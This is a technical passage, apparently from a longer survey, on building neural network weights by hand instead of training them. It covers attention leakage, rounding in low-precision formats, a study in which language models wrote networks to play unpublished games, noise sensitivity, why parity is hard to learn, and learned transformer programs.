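With 1,000 competitors and a gap of 10, this is 1,000 × 0.0000454, or about 4.5%. The bound in the recipes by Yang and colleagues, 2n · e^(−b), is twice as large because it counts the leaked attention both where it is missing and where it arrives.

The effect of a 4.5% leak depends on the values the head reads. If every position holds a 0 or a 1, the result is off by at most 0.045, which an MLP can correct by rounding. But if the right position holds 7, all 1,000 competitors hold 500, and each competitor scores exactly 10 lower, the head returns about 28. One-hot blocks waste space, but unlike compact numerical codes, they limit this error because none of their entries exceeds 1.

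The leak also grows with input length. At a gap of 10, half the attention leaks once there are 22,000 competing positions. In a method by Yang and colleagues, the designer fixes a maximum length N and scales the scores until the gap is ln(8N), which is 9.0 for 1,000 positions. A head that fetches a bit then returns a value within ¼ of the correct one, and the next MLP rounds it to exactly 0 or 1.

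Tracr's scores have a much larger gap, at least 50, so even a million competitors would together receive only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the attention. In FP32, a gap of about 104 removes this leak, because e^(−104) is too small to store and becomes zero.

The leak also stays small if distant positions score much worse than near ones. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* proves that if scores drop by at least b with every step away from the right position, the error is at most 4e^(−b) times the largest value, however long the input is. The parabola that Percepta uses to find addresses meets this condition, since its scores fall by 1, then 3, then 5. Multiplying those scores by 10 keeps the error below 0.02% of the largest value.

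But larger scores don't correct a wrong query. If an earlier layer computes the address as 3.4 instead of 3, the parabola still peaks closer to 3 than to 4, but the gap between their scores shrinks from 1 to 0.2. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the gap only to 2. A formula in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* then gives address 3 a share of 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%, so the head mixes in 12% of the unrelated value at address 4. Inside a pretrained model, normalisation layers would also rescale the vectors used to compute the scores, which would change the gap.

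### Counts that round to the same number

Rounding is useful when it deletes a leak, but it is harmful when a head counts. A head that attends equally to a start marker and k tokens stores the count as 1/(k + 1). To recover the count, the network must tell 1/n from 1/(n + 1), and these differ by only

1/n − 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n(n + 1))

BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so its numbers between 1/256 and 1/128 are 1/32,768 apart. The difference between 1/n and 1/(n + 1) falls below this spacing at n = 181, but the first two neighbouring fractions to round to the same number are 1/190 and 1/191. This collision makes the extended sorter fail.

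On longer inputs, most fractions collide in this way. The 256 fractions from 1/257 to 1/512 share 128 BF16 numbers, and the next 512 fractions also share 128. For example, 1/499, 1/500, 1/501 and 1/502 all become the same number. This breaks a program that needs the exact count of nouns, but not one that only tests whether about half of the tokens are nouns. In FP32, neighbouring fractions stay distinct until n is above 11 million.

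The precision of intermediate steps matters too. A running total of ones in BF16 stops growing at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. Attention software normally avoids this by keeping its running sums in FP32, even when its inputs are in BF16.

Low precision also causes problems in trained networks. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) investigated why some training runs collapse in low precision. All six runs that kept both the running output of attention and its running statistics in BF16 collapsed, after 700 to 1,400 steps. Keeping just one of the two in BF16 was enough to cause a collapse. With both in FP32, the same code ran without collapsing, in one case for more than 103,000 steps. Trained language models also have trouble with counting and copying. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) traces this partly to different inputs producing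 almost the same final vector, a problem that low precision makes worse.

A trained network reached its accuracy on hardware that rounds, so its weights at least work at the precision used in training. A proof on paper does not ensure that hand-set weights will work when rounded.

Small errors can also grow as they pass through a network. Yang and colleagues show that attention and MLP layers multiply an incoming error by at most a constant that depends on the weights. If each of six layers multiplied errors by 10, an error of one ten-millionth would grow to 0.1. Error-correcting layers like the one in Giannou's computer can stop this growth.

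### Twenty unpublished games

In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Jens Lehmann (2026) measured how fragile written weights are. He had language models write networks for 20 unpublished games, so the models couldn't have memorised a solution. The games involve mazes, colour matching, timing and hidden states, and they resemble those in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small visual puzzles. Each screen is a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours.

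The models received each game's source code, with the solvers and about half of the levels removed. Their networks then had to play the missing levels, often in an unfamiliar visual style or from a position reached by a few random moves. The models could not train, fit or search for weights, but they could revise their work up to three times after seeing results on the levels they knew.

The main network in the study has a fixed design with 57,289 parameters. It consists of convolutions, which apply the same small filter everywhere on the grid, and a block that runs 128 times per move, for example to spread a signal through a maze. It isn't a transformer and has no attention heads, so the leaks calculated above can't occur in it, but noise and rounding can still cause errors.

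Lehmann also let the models design networks of their own from a set of basic operations. For comparison, they wrote Python programs, both without restrictions and under roughly the same limits as the self-designed networks. The table shows how often each player completed the missing levels, after feedback:

| Author | Fixed network | Own network | Python, similar limits | Python, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
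| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43% | 84% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 68% | 87% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 33% | 74% | 87% | 98% |

The written networks do play the games. Repeating the solution to the most similar known level succeeds 2.5% of the time, and the best fixed pattern of moves succeeds 3.9% of the time. When Lehmann switched off the part of one network that its author had described as a flood fill, the network's success rate in its maze game dropped from 97% to zero.

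The models could express much less in the fixed network than in Python, especially for hard games. On average, the four models' fixed networks completed 89% of levels in the easy games, 27% in the hard ones and none in the hardest, while their Python programs completed between 96% and 99% in all three groups. Writing weights also seems to require the same understanding of a game as writing a program. When a model's first program solved fewer than half of a game's missing levels, its first networks for that game solved only 2% of those levels in the fixed design and 6% in the model's own design.

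Most of the gain from self-designed networks came from connecting the operations differently. When the models could rearrange the fixed network's operations but not add new ones, they averaged 73%, compared with 43% for the original arrangement. New operations, such as multiplying two signals, added another six points.

### Programs in the form of weights

The self-designed networks look much like compiled ones. 93% of their parameters are zero, and 90% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. In the fixed network, 97% are zero and 86% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. Many of the self-designed networks use ordinary logic, computing AND as the product of two signals and NOT as 1 − min(max(0, x), 1).

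Lehmann hypothesises that the models work out a program first and then express it in weights. Others had suspected the same of Astra's Breakout player. His comparison of programs and weights doesn't prove this, since models might do worse in any format that is harder to write than Python. His rules also favoured program-like networks because they banned any kind of fitting.

The weights did not make the programs faster either. On a single processor thread, both kinds of network take about 36 milliseconds per move, compared with 0.8 for a typical Python program. On a graphics processor, the fixed network takes about 5 milliseconds and the self-designed ones take 24, though special preparation reduces the 24 to about 5. The self-designed networks have fewer parameters than the fixed one, but they split their work into thousands of small operations. A written network would therefore need some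 other advantage over the program, such as the ability to improve through training.

### Noise of one part in ten million

To test how precisely the weights have to be right, Lehmann added random noise to 18 fixed networks by Astra, Sol and Terra, which covered six of the games. He scaled the noise to the typical size (the root mean square) of the weights in each matrix. He did the same to 18 self-designed networks:

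| | No noise | One part in 10 million | One part in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network, noise on all weights | 51% | 31% | 5% |
| Fixed network, noise on nonzero weights only | 51% | 45% | 8% |
| Own network, noise on all weights | 95% | 72% | 44% |

The smallest relative change FP32 can represent is about one part in ten million. With noise at this level, most of the damage to the fixed networks comes from changes to the zero weights. A zero weight cuts a neuron off from an input, and any noise in that weight reconnects them.

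Being round numbers partly protects the nonzero weights from the noise. In a matrix where 3% of the weights are 1 and the rest are 0, the typical weight size is 0.17, so the noise is about 0.00000002. Near 1, the numbers that FP32 can store are at least 0.00000006 apart, so most of the ones round straight back to 1. Rounding doesn't remove the noise from the zeros, because FP32 can store extremely small numbers near zero.

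It is still surprising that such small errors change the outcome, because the networks weren't choosing between almost equal moves. The median gap between the best two scores was 99% of the higher one. Repetition probably contributes. If an error of one part in ten million grew by 10% each time the fixed network's block ran, it would reach about 2% after 128 runs. At 15% growth, it would reach almost 600%.

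Ordinary rounding can have the same effect. Graphics processors often speed up convolutions with TF32, a format that keeps 11 significant binary digits. When Lehmann switched from FP32 to TF32, 11 of 60 written networks changed some of their moves, on 355 of 3,666 steps in total. He attributes this to large weights and exact cancellations. For example, a neuron with weights 2,049 and −2,048 should return 1 if both inputs are 1, but TF32 rounds 2,049 to 2,048, so the neuron returns 0.

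The noise tests covered only written weights, so they don't measure how much more fragile written weights are than trained weights. But developers routinely run trained language models with weights rounded to eight bits or fewer, which introduces far larger errors than one part in ten thousand. Five of the 18 self-designed networks lost more than half of their success with noise of one part in ten million, but five others kept theirs even at one part in ten thousand, so written weights aren't necessarily extremely fragile.

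### The first training update

Since a network is differentiable, people could in principle write a rough version by hand and let training improve it. Lehmann tried this with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that also trained the comparison networks for Breakout. Training reduced the average success of the 18 hand-written fixed networks from 50% to 1%, and nearly all of that drop had occurred by the first checkpoint, after 16,000 moves.

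By that point, the weights had changed by only about one part in ten thousand overall. Random changes of the same size did about as much damage, leaving 6% success compared with 4% for PPO. The size of the change is therefore enough to explain the collapse, regardless of what PPO was optimizing. Weights this sensitive to small changes lie in a sharp minimum, which also features in explanations of why training fails to find programs that compute parity.

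Gentler training did less damage but brought no improvement. One version kept all the zeros fixed and penalised changes in behaviour. It ended at 8 to 10%, so protecting the zeros was evidently not enough. Plain gradient descent with very small steps ended at 22 to 25%.

These experiments are a harsh test of whether writing and training can be combined, because the games reward a player only for completing a level. Training from random weights never got above 2% either, and extra rewards for getting closer to a solution didn't help. Some of the written networks almost never succeeded even before training, so the result depends mainly on three or four games. Lehmann didn't test supervised fine-tuning, which could give the network a much clearer signal by training it on examples of correct moves.

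### Asking for sturdier weights

Lehmann then asked three of the models for weights that would still work under noise of one part in a thousand, and warned them against exact zeros, exact cancellations and very large weights. Astra and Sol succeeded, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not. Astra's new networks scored 60% without noise, down from 63%, and 53% under the requested noise. Sol's scored 48% without noise, down from 56%, and 41% under the requested noise. Both models' new networks tolerated about 10,000 times as much noise as their earlier ones.

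This is good evidence that a designer can plan for noise, if someone asks for it. But it didn't make the networks trainable. The following comparison covers 15 pairs of networks by all three models, except that the last two figures for ordinary weights leave out three networks whose first update produced infinite or undefined values:

| | Ordinary weights | Noise-resistant weights |
|---|---|---|
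| Success before any change | 57% | 48% |
| Under noise of one part in 10,000 | 5% | 45% |
| After PPO's first update | 4% | 10% |
| After a random update of the same size | 5% | 14% |
| Typical size of the first update | 0.003% | 0.1% |

PPO's first update changed the noise-resistant weights by a much larger proportion. One likely reason is that avoiding large weights makes weights smaller throughout the network, so optimiser steps of similar absolute size change them proportionally more. The networks also played much worse when they chose moves at random with probabilities based on the moves' scores, as PPO requires during training.

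Training from random weights also failed for the self-designed networks. Lehmann kept the structure of 20 networks that Astra had designed, one for each game, and trained new weights for them by imitation. The teacher was an exact solver in one version and a model's own Python program in the other. The trained weights completed 1% of the missing levels, while Astra's completed 89%. They also completed only 1% of the levels used for training, so the networks had failed to learn at all. In the fixed network, the same methods fitted at least 90% of those levels.

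Many of Astra's designs switch signals on or off with hard limits. Where a signal stays beyond such a limit, small changes to the weights before it don't affect the output, so gradient descent has no gradient to follow. In nine of the 20 networks, at least 99% of the weights had no gradient at the start of training. Other training runs became unstable or reached the six-hour time limit. A different starting point or a slower method might still work. But as with Giannou's error correction, flat regions block learning, so designers may have to choose whether each part of a network is exact or trainable.

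Training a network before repairing it by hand turned out to be mostly unnecessary. Lehmann gave Astra and Sol networks that PPO had trained with almost no success and asked them to edit the weights. The edited networks were about as good as the ones they made from scratch, but in 21 of 23 cases they had replaced more than 99.9% of the weights.

### New colours and new levels

The written networks were much sturdier than the trained ones when the screen changed. Each game has ten visual styles, which may rotate the board, redraw the objects or give them different colours. The models could see five of the styles in the source code. The table compares success in these styles with success in the other five, on levels that were available to both the writers and the training algorithms:

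| Fixed network | Known styles | New styles |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 78% |
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 43% |
| Trained to imitate an exact solver | 92% | 13% |
| Trained to imitate a Python program | 89% | 15% |
| Trained with PPO | 46% | 12% |
| Trained to imitate a solver, with varied colours and rotations | 21% | 21% |

The difference comes partly from the networks' first layers. Many of the hand-written filters treat a whole set of colours alike or repeat the same detector for several colours, whereas the trained filters give each of the 16 colours its own pattern. A trained network can therefore learn that red squares are walls, which fails when the walls are blue, while a hand-written one can detect walls by their shape.

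The written networks also did better on the missing levels. Astra's completed 56% of them, whereas no training method that used only the known levels got above 11%. The fixed design didn't cause the low scores, since it completed 90% of the missing levels when Lehmann trained it on those as well. But when the colours were rearranged in a way it had never seen, it completed only 26%, while Astra's networks did as well as before.

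These results don't show that writing weights is generally better than learning them. The models read the source code, which defines the game's objects and rules, while the training algorithms received only 15 to 30 starting positions per game and variations on them. Lehmann therefore presents the result as a comparison of access to information. Training with varied colours and rotations could have narrowed the gap, but the networks trained this way never properly learned even the known levels, so these runs are a weak test of what training can do.

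### Robust weights and robust behaviour

Noise and training change a network's weights, while a new visual style changes its input. A network can withstand one kind of change and not the other. Astra's fixed networks work on new inputs but fail after a tiny change to their weights. Similarly, an ordinary sorting program works on lists its author never saw, but it usually breaks if somebody changes one character of its code at random.

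The kind of robustness a component needs depends on its use. A small controller that always runs with the same weights on the same hardware needs to handle unfamiliar inputs, which a good specification helps with, but it doesn't need to withstand noise in its weights. A component inside a language model may also have to withstand changes to its weights, because developers may round all the model's weights to save memory or continue training the whole model. They could exclude the component from both, but then it couldn't adapt as the rest of the model changed.

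Another option is to keep the program that generates the weights and run it again when conditions change. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that edit the weights of trained networks to improve them. Copying the changes from one network into another, independently trained network did not reproduce the improvement, but running the same program on the second network did, because the program calculated new changes from that network's weights.

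## Programs that training finds and programs it misses

For some small tasks, gradient descent arrives at nearly the same weights a person can derive on paper. For others, correct weights exist but training almost never finds them. Setting weights by hand is most useful for tasks where training fails, though people can also draw designs from networks that train successfully.

### Adding numbers on a dial

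Modular addition, or clock-face arithmetic, works with a dial of any size p, numbered from 0 to p − 1. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) gave a formula for the weights of a two-layer MLP that adds n and m in this way. The inputs are one-hot, so the first layer simply looks up one weight for each number. For hidden neuron k, these weights are

cos(2πkn/p + a_k) and cos(2πkm/p + b_k)

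The neuron adds the two and squares the result. The second layer connects neuron k to each possible answer q with the weight

cos(2πkq/p + c_k)

The shifts a_k and b_k are random, and c_k = a_k + b_k.

The squaring does the work. It produces several terms, and one of them is the cosine of the two angles added together, which contains n + m. Multiplying this term by the second-layer weight gives, among other things, half of

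cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p)

The three shifts have cancelled out. If q is the right answer, n + m − q is a multiple of p, so this cosine is 1 for every neuron and the contributions add up. For any other q, they cancel. On a dial with five numbers, 3 + 4 makes 2:

| Answer q | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0 |
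| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0 |

The other terms are cosines that keep their random shifts, so their sum typically grows only like √N with N neurons, while the useful sum grows in proportion to N. The network therefore needs many more than five neurons, with several copies of each frequency.

Gromov then trained the same kind of network on about half of the 9,409 possible sums for p = 97. It soon got all the training sums right but failed on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on those rose suddenly, a delay called grokking. By then its weights were also waves, and their shifts roughly satisfied c_k = a_k + b_k. The trained weights were noisier than the formula's, but the trained network needed fewer neurons to reach perfect accuracy because training could adjust the shifts to cancel the unwanted terms instead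 of relying on chance. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) found a similar match for sums of four numbers.

The formula also works for n² + m² if n² and m² replace n and m in the first layer. For (n + m)², it gets about half of the answers right, because most squares have two square roots and the formula uses only one. A designer could fix this by adding together the second-layer weights for both roots.

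The network could learn multiplication through training, but Gromov had no formula for the weights. If p is prime, logarithms turn multiplication of nonzero numbers into addition. On the five-number dial, for example, the powers of 2 run through 1, 2, 4 and 3 and then repeat, so 3 × 4 is 2³ × 2² = 2⁵, which is 2. The exponents add on a dial with four numbers, so the addition formula can handle them.

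The function n³ + nm² + m was the opposite case. Even after training on 90% of the pairs, the network got no more than 1% of the rest right, about the same as guessing. But anyone who knows the function can write a lookup table with one neuron for each of the 9,409 pairs.

### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is the best-known task of this second kind. Shaw's team trained eight transformers on it, and all of them failed on longer strings. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, had already built an exact transformer for parity by hand. Without layer normalisation, its answers are right but become less confident as strings get longer, and the loss approaches that of a coin toss. Normalisation fixes this completely only if the designer removes the small constant that software normally adds to prevent division by zero. *A completely uniform transformer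 for parity* (2025) gives another construction with three layers.

Chiang and Cholak couldn't get training to find their solution, and they noticed that a small change to one particular parameter increased the loss sharply. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that every transformer for parity has this problem when inputs are long. Their argument uses average sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For three bits, it is 3 for parity, 1.5 for the majority vote and 1 for "return the first bit". For n bits, it is n for parity, grows like √n for majority and stays at 1 for the first bit. The argument then goes as follows:

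1. A transformer for parity must react strongly to every single bit.
2. Attention averages over positions, so one bit among n typically changes the result by only about 1/n. Something has to amplify this change.
3. Layer normalisation can do so. If a vector's entries are almost equal, with a standard deviation of 0.001, it magnifies differences a thousandfold. For parity, either the weights or this magnification must grow with the length of the input.
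4. The entries are almost equal only if the weights cancel each other almost exactly. Suppose a small random change to the weights raises the standard deviation to 0.01. The magnification then drops from 1,000 to 100.
5. The altered network no longer reacts strongly enough to single bits, so it computes some less sensitive function instead of parity.

The loss is therefore low at the exact solution and high all around it, which makes the minimum sharp. Hahn and Rofin proved that when a network outputs +1 or −1, even a tiny random change to its weights causes a mean squared change in its output on long inputs of at least the sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a term that is negligible in wide networks. This ratio is 1 for parity but shrinks towards zero for majority, so the theorem predicts no such difficulty for majority.

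This also explains why networks that learn parity on short strings fail on long ones. Gradient descent gets close to the exact solution but doesn't reach it, and the remaining error makes the answer wrong once the input is long enough.

Hahn and Rofin tested the theory by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, while for three less sensitive functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In successful runs with 25 bits, the loss fell suddenly when sharpness jumped. So training can find parity at a fixed, moderate length. The theorem covers only the limit of long inputs and describes the shape of the loss, not the path training takes.

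The difficulty goes away if the network writes out the parity so far after each bit. Each step then depends only on the previous result and one new bit, and sharpness stayed low even at lengths around 300. ALTA's looping program also works one bit at a time, but ordinary training didn't find the loop, so sharpness is probably not the only obstacle.

### Twenty-five weights for the Game of Life

In Conway's Game of Life, every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Springer and Kenyon showed in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) that a convolutional network with 25 weights can compute one step of the game. The network has two 3 × 3 filters, a third filter that combines them, and an output neuron.

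Such a network is easy to fill in by hand. Let t be twice the number of live neighbours, plus 1 if the cell itself is alive. The cell should be alive in the next step exactly when t is 5, 6 or 7. The first filter computes a = max(0, t − 7), the second computes b = max(0, 5 − t), and the third computes max(0, 1 − a − b):

| t | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
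| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A two-layer network can compute one step of Conway's Game of Life with 23 parameters, according to *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024). Springer and Kenyon's network has two more, for its output neuron. Stacking copies of the two layers lets a network compute several steps in one pass.

Springer and Kenyon found that training rarely succeeds in a network this small. One likely reason is that the network has no spare filters. If training changes one of its two filters so that its output is always zero, that filter's gradient vanishes and no other filter can replace it. Gromov's network, by contrast, holds many copies of each wave. Gradient descent often seems to need such redundancy, even when a network designed by hand can work without it.

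### Predicting what training will find

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* proposed the RASP-L conjecture, which is that a transformer trained on short inputs is likely to work on longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a version of RASP that has no loops or branches and permits only operations that transformers seem able to learn.

Copying a string is a good example. If all its tokens are different, as in "b c a", a short program can copy it by looking up the last token it wrote in the original string and writing the one after it. In "b c b a", "b" occurs twice, so after writing "b" this program can't determine whether "c" or "a" comes next.

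The paper's conjectured rule was consistent with experiments on a range of algorithmic tasks. The paper also used the rule to improve training, and reported the first strong results for transformers trained from scratch on parity and addition with inputs longer than those in training. These results support the rule better than a list of successes and failures would, because the rule guided the changes to training.

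According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), nobody knew of RASP-L programs for parity, addition or copying in their ordinary form. But each task can be solved by repeating a single RASP-L program, with the number of repetitions depending on the input. Looped transformers trained with a suitable number of steps for each input did better on long inputs than the alternatives. Because the researchers built the loop into the model, training only had to find the step to repeat.

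The conjecture has two weaknesses. A task without a known program may still have one, and the designers of RASP-L chose its restrictions with learnability in mind, so it is unsurprising that its programs are learnable. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave the idea stronger theoretical support in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They proved that transformers with a causal mask and learned position embeddings can generalise to longer inputs on a large family of problems, and their theory correctly predicted successes and failures in experiments.

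Later versions of the theory use C-RASP, the counting language, because researchers can often prove that a task has no C-RASP program. Zetzsche and colleagues call this the most predictive account so far, but point out a serious gap. No algorithm can calculate, for every C-RASP program, how long the training inputs must be. We may therefore be able to predict that a network will eventually generalise without knowing whether it needs inputs of 50 tokens or a billion. Earlier work had proved that the required length can grow exponentially for transformers with fixed precision. Zetzsche's team reduced this to polynomial growth by measuring strings in compressed form, in which a thousand a's in a row count as "a, 1,000 times".

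### Turning trained transformers back into programs

If networks generalise because they have learned a short program, we should be able to extract that program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* attempts this with small GPT-2-style models, trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on up to 150. The method first translates the whole transformer into D-RASP, then removes every operation that hardly affects the output. The extraction counts as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the remaining program gives the same answer as the model at every position that matters.

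| | Models that generalised | Successfully decompiled | Models that did not generalise | Successfully decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 tasks | 8 | 3 tasks | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 languages | 9 | 3 languages | 0 |

In one case, the translation of a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string has 16,201,616 lines, and it can be reduced to a three-line program that does the same job. The short program counts all the characters with one attention head that spreads its attention evenly, and uses the counts as scores.

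Some extracted programs match the ones people had proposed. The copying model uses the method described above for strings without repeats. The hand-designed sorter counts smaller numbers, but the trained sorting model uses a different method, suited to writing the answer one token at a time. At each step, it attends to numbers slightly larger than the one it just wrote, and most strongly to the smallest of them. Given 10, 15, 4, 9, it writes 4, then 9, then 10, then 15. When no larger number is left, its attention spreads out, and an MLP turns this into an end marker.

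A failed extraction doesn't prove that a model contains no program. The method replaces layer normalisation with a linear operation, and some models don't work after that change. It handled bracket languages with nesting depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed at depth 3 for this reason. The researchers also don't expect a whole language model to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

### Learning within a programming language

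Another approach is to restrict the network from the start so that whatever it learns is a program. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed such a transformer in *Learning Transformer Programs*. It gives every variable its own dimensions, as Tracr does. Training selects one variable as each head's query, one as its key and one as its value, and the head's output becomes a new variable.

A head also learns a table that assigns one key value to every query value. For example, the entry for position 5 might be position 4. The head then attends to the nearest position with the matching key, or to the start marker if no key matches. Other heads count matches instead of copying a value, and the MLPs are lookup tables that read two variables and write one.

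All of these choices are discrete, so gradient descent can't adjust them in small steps. Friedman and colleagues therefore gave every option a trainable score and had the network use a weighted mixture of the options. The weights come from a softmax over the scores, each divided by a temperature T. Ignoring the random noise the method adds, two options with scores of 1 and 0 get weights of 0.58 and 0.42 at the initial temperature of 3. By the end of training, T is 0.01 and the first option has practically all the weight. The network then keeps only the highest-scoring option for each choice, and a converter turns every head and MLP into a Python function. The resulting program computes exactly what the discrete network computes.

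In the simplest experiment, the input alternates letters and numbers, as in "a1b2b2a", and for each letter the network must give the number that followed that letter the last time it appeared. The trained program made no errors on the test set. It used two attention heads, one that attends to the previous token and one that attends to a number preceded by the current letter.

### Accuracy by task

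Friedman and colleagues also trained programs for the tasks from the original RASP paper, on inputs of up to 16 tokens for brackets and eight for everything else. They measured the share of individual output tokens that were correct. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, repeated the experiments with 2,160 models and also counted how often the entire answer was right. The table gives the best model for each task, in per cent:

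| Task | Tokens, 2023 | Tokens, 2026 | Entire answers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sorting | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reversal | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Brackets, one type | 99.3 | 99.9 | 98.6 |
| Brackets, two types | 99.1 | 99.4 | 95.8 |
| Double histogram | 98.4 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Most frequent | 75.7 | 82.9 | 16.5 |
| Addition, one or two digits | – | 75.1 | 2.7 |
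| Addition with position hints | – | 91.5 | 39.7 |

The last three rows show how misleading token accuracy can be. This component gets 83% of its tokens right but answers five out of six questions wrongly.

These tasks are also very small. When Friedman's team doubled both the maximum length and the vocabulary size from eight to 16, accuracy fell on most tasks. Ordinary transformers lost much less accuracy, and in the hardest case they scored more than 50 percentage points higher.

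Some of the loss comes from replacing mixtures of options with firm choices. In one of Lee's addition runs, the network got 90.5% of answers entirely right while it could still mix options. The program extracted at that moment got 14.2% right. In another experiment, five double-histogram networks all scored above 99.8% during training, but only one kept a perfect score to the end.

The results on language were better than these problems suggest. For finding names of people, places and organisations in news articles, the learned program had an F1 score (which combines missed names and false alarms) of 76.1. An ordinary transformer scored 70.5, and labelling each word with its most common tag scored 66.2. On three of the four text classification tasks, the three methods scored within about two points of each other, but counting words did much worse at sorting questions by type:

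| Task | Word counts only | Ordinary transformer | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Positive or negative film review | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Objective or subjective sentence | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| Topic of a news story | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

The ordinary transformers were small and had no pretraining beyond ready-made word vectors, which the programs also used. On film reviews, neither the transformers nor the programs did noticeably better than counting words, so that result provides little evidence about learning programs.

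### Reading and repairing the programs

The programs are readable in that anyone can follow them line by line in a debugger. For example, in the names program, one head copies the category of the previous word, and a category that includes "at" and "In" makes a place name more likely. But even after automatic shortening, the best programs for the RASP tasks were still 160 to 892 lines long. The histogram program has 160 lines, including library functions, compared with one line in RASP.

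Many of the rules are also heuristics. One head in a sorting program looks for a 1 near the beginning of the answer and for a 4 further along. This is often right for short lists of small numbers, but it isn't a method of sorting. Lee and colleagues studied two programs for the "most frequent" task, each with more than 2,000 lines and 96 heads and MLPs. They could explain individual mistakes, in which a correct count pushed the final score towards the wrong answer, but couldn't work out the overall algorithm.

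Even so, readable code made one repair straightforward. A histogram program had a perfect test score but answered "six" when given seven 4s. The code showed that it had counted to seven correctly but had no label for seven, because no training example had needed that answer. Lee's team added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, which gave the right answer on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values. An exhaustive test like this settles the representation condition, and here it was applied to trained weights instead of handwritten ones. Changes to the training data, the network and the length of training also raised the share of entirely correct addition answers from 2.7% to 76.3%, though a search still found mistakes.

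Other researchers have tried to improve the method. Lai-Dang, Kang and Son proposed Adaptive Transformer Programs in 2025 to narrow the performance gap. When Lee and colleagues added several of their changes, average token accuracy on the "most frequent" task dropped from 82% to 65%, though this result comes from one implementation on one task. *Weights to Code* (2026) introduces another design, the Discrete Transformer, also intended for extracting programs that people can read and verify.

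### What people supply and what training supplies

In learned transformer programs, people specify the form (which kinds of operation exist and how variables are stored), and training supplies the content (such as which variable a head reads and what its table says). This helps with the specification condition, since nobody has to write a rule for recognising place names. But the content then has the same gaps as the training data, like the missing seven.

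The form also limits which programs training can find. Each query value matches only one key value, so a head can't easily select "every smaller number", the first step of the hand-designed sorter. When Friedman and colleagues allowed several matches, accuracy stayed about the same and the programs became harder to understand.

In other cases, the form allows a good program and training still misses it. Reversal has a simple solution with two heads: fetch the position of the end marker, subtract the current position, and fetch the token found there. With 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 16, a two-layer network trained from random weights got only 23 to 24% of tokens right. Friedman's team then set parts of this solution by hand before training and left the rest random:

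| Left for training to find | Token accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23%, 24%, 24% |
| The MLP's table and the final classifier | 100%, 100%, 81% |
| The same, plus which variables the MLP reads | 95%, 94%, 95% |
| The same as in row two, plus the first head's table | 99%, 84%, 78% |
| The same as in row two, plus the second head's table | 38%, 40%, 19% |
| The same as in row two, plus which variables the first head reads | 36%, 44%, 42% |
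| The same as in row two, plus which variables the second head reads | 17%, 14%, 20% |

Training had little trouble learning to subtract one position from another, even though the subtraction is tedious to write out as a table. A person can specify in a sentence which positions the attention heads should attend to, but training mostly failed to find this.

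## Putting compiled components inside trained language models

Most of the networks described so far perform only one task. To meet the composition condition, a component must work inside a trained language model without harming the model's other abilities. In November 2026, several researchers reported coming close to this, mostly by keeping the component separate from the model.

### Why a Tracr part doesn't fit

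Tracr reserves dimensions for each variable, but a trained model has no unused dimensions. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) tried to free enough of the 2,560 dimensions in Granite 4.2 3B, a small IBM language model, to hold an arithmetic circuit. The attempt raised Granite's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 14 to 1,743.

Normalisation is the next obstacle, because Granite divides each vector by its root mean square, which depends on everything else in the vector. This scales the component's signals by an unknown factor that can vary more than 250-fold, so an entry that should be 7 may arrive as 0.7 or 70.

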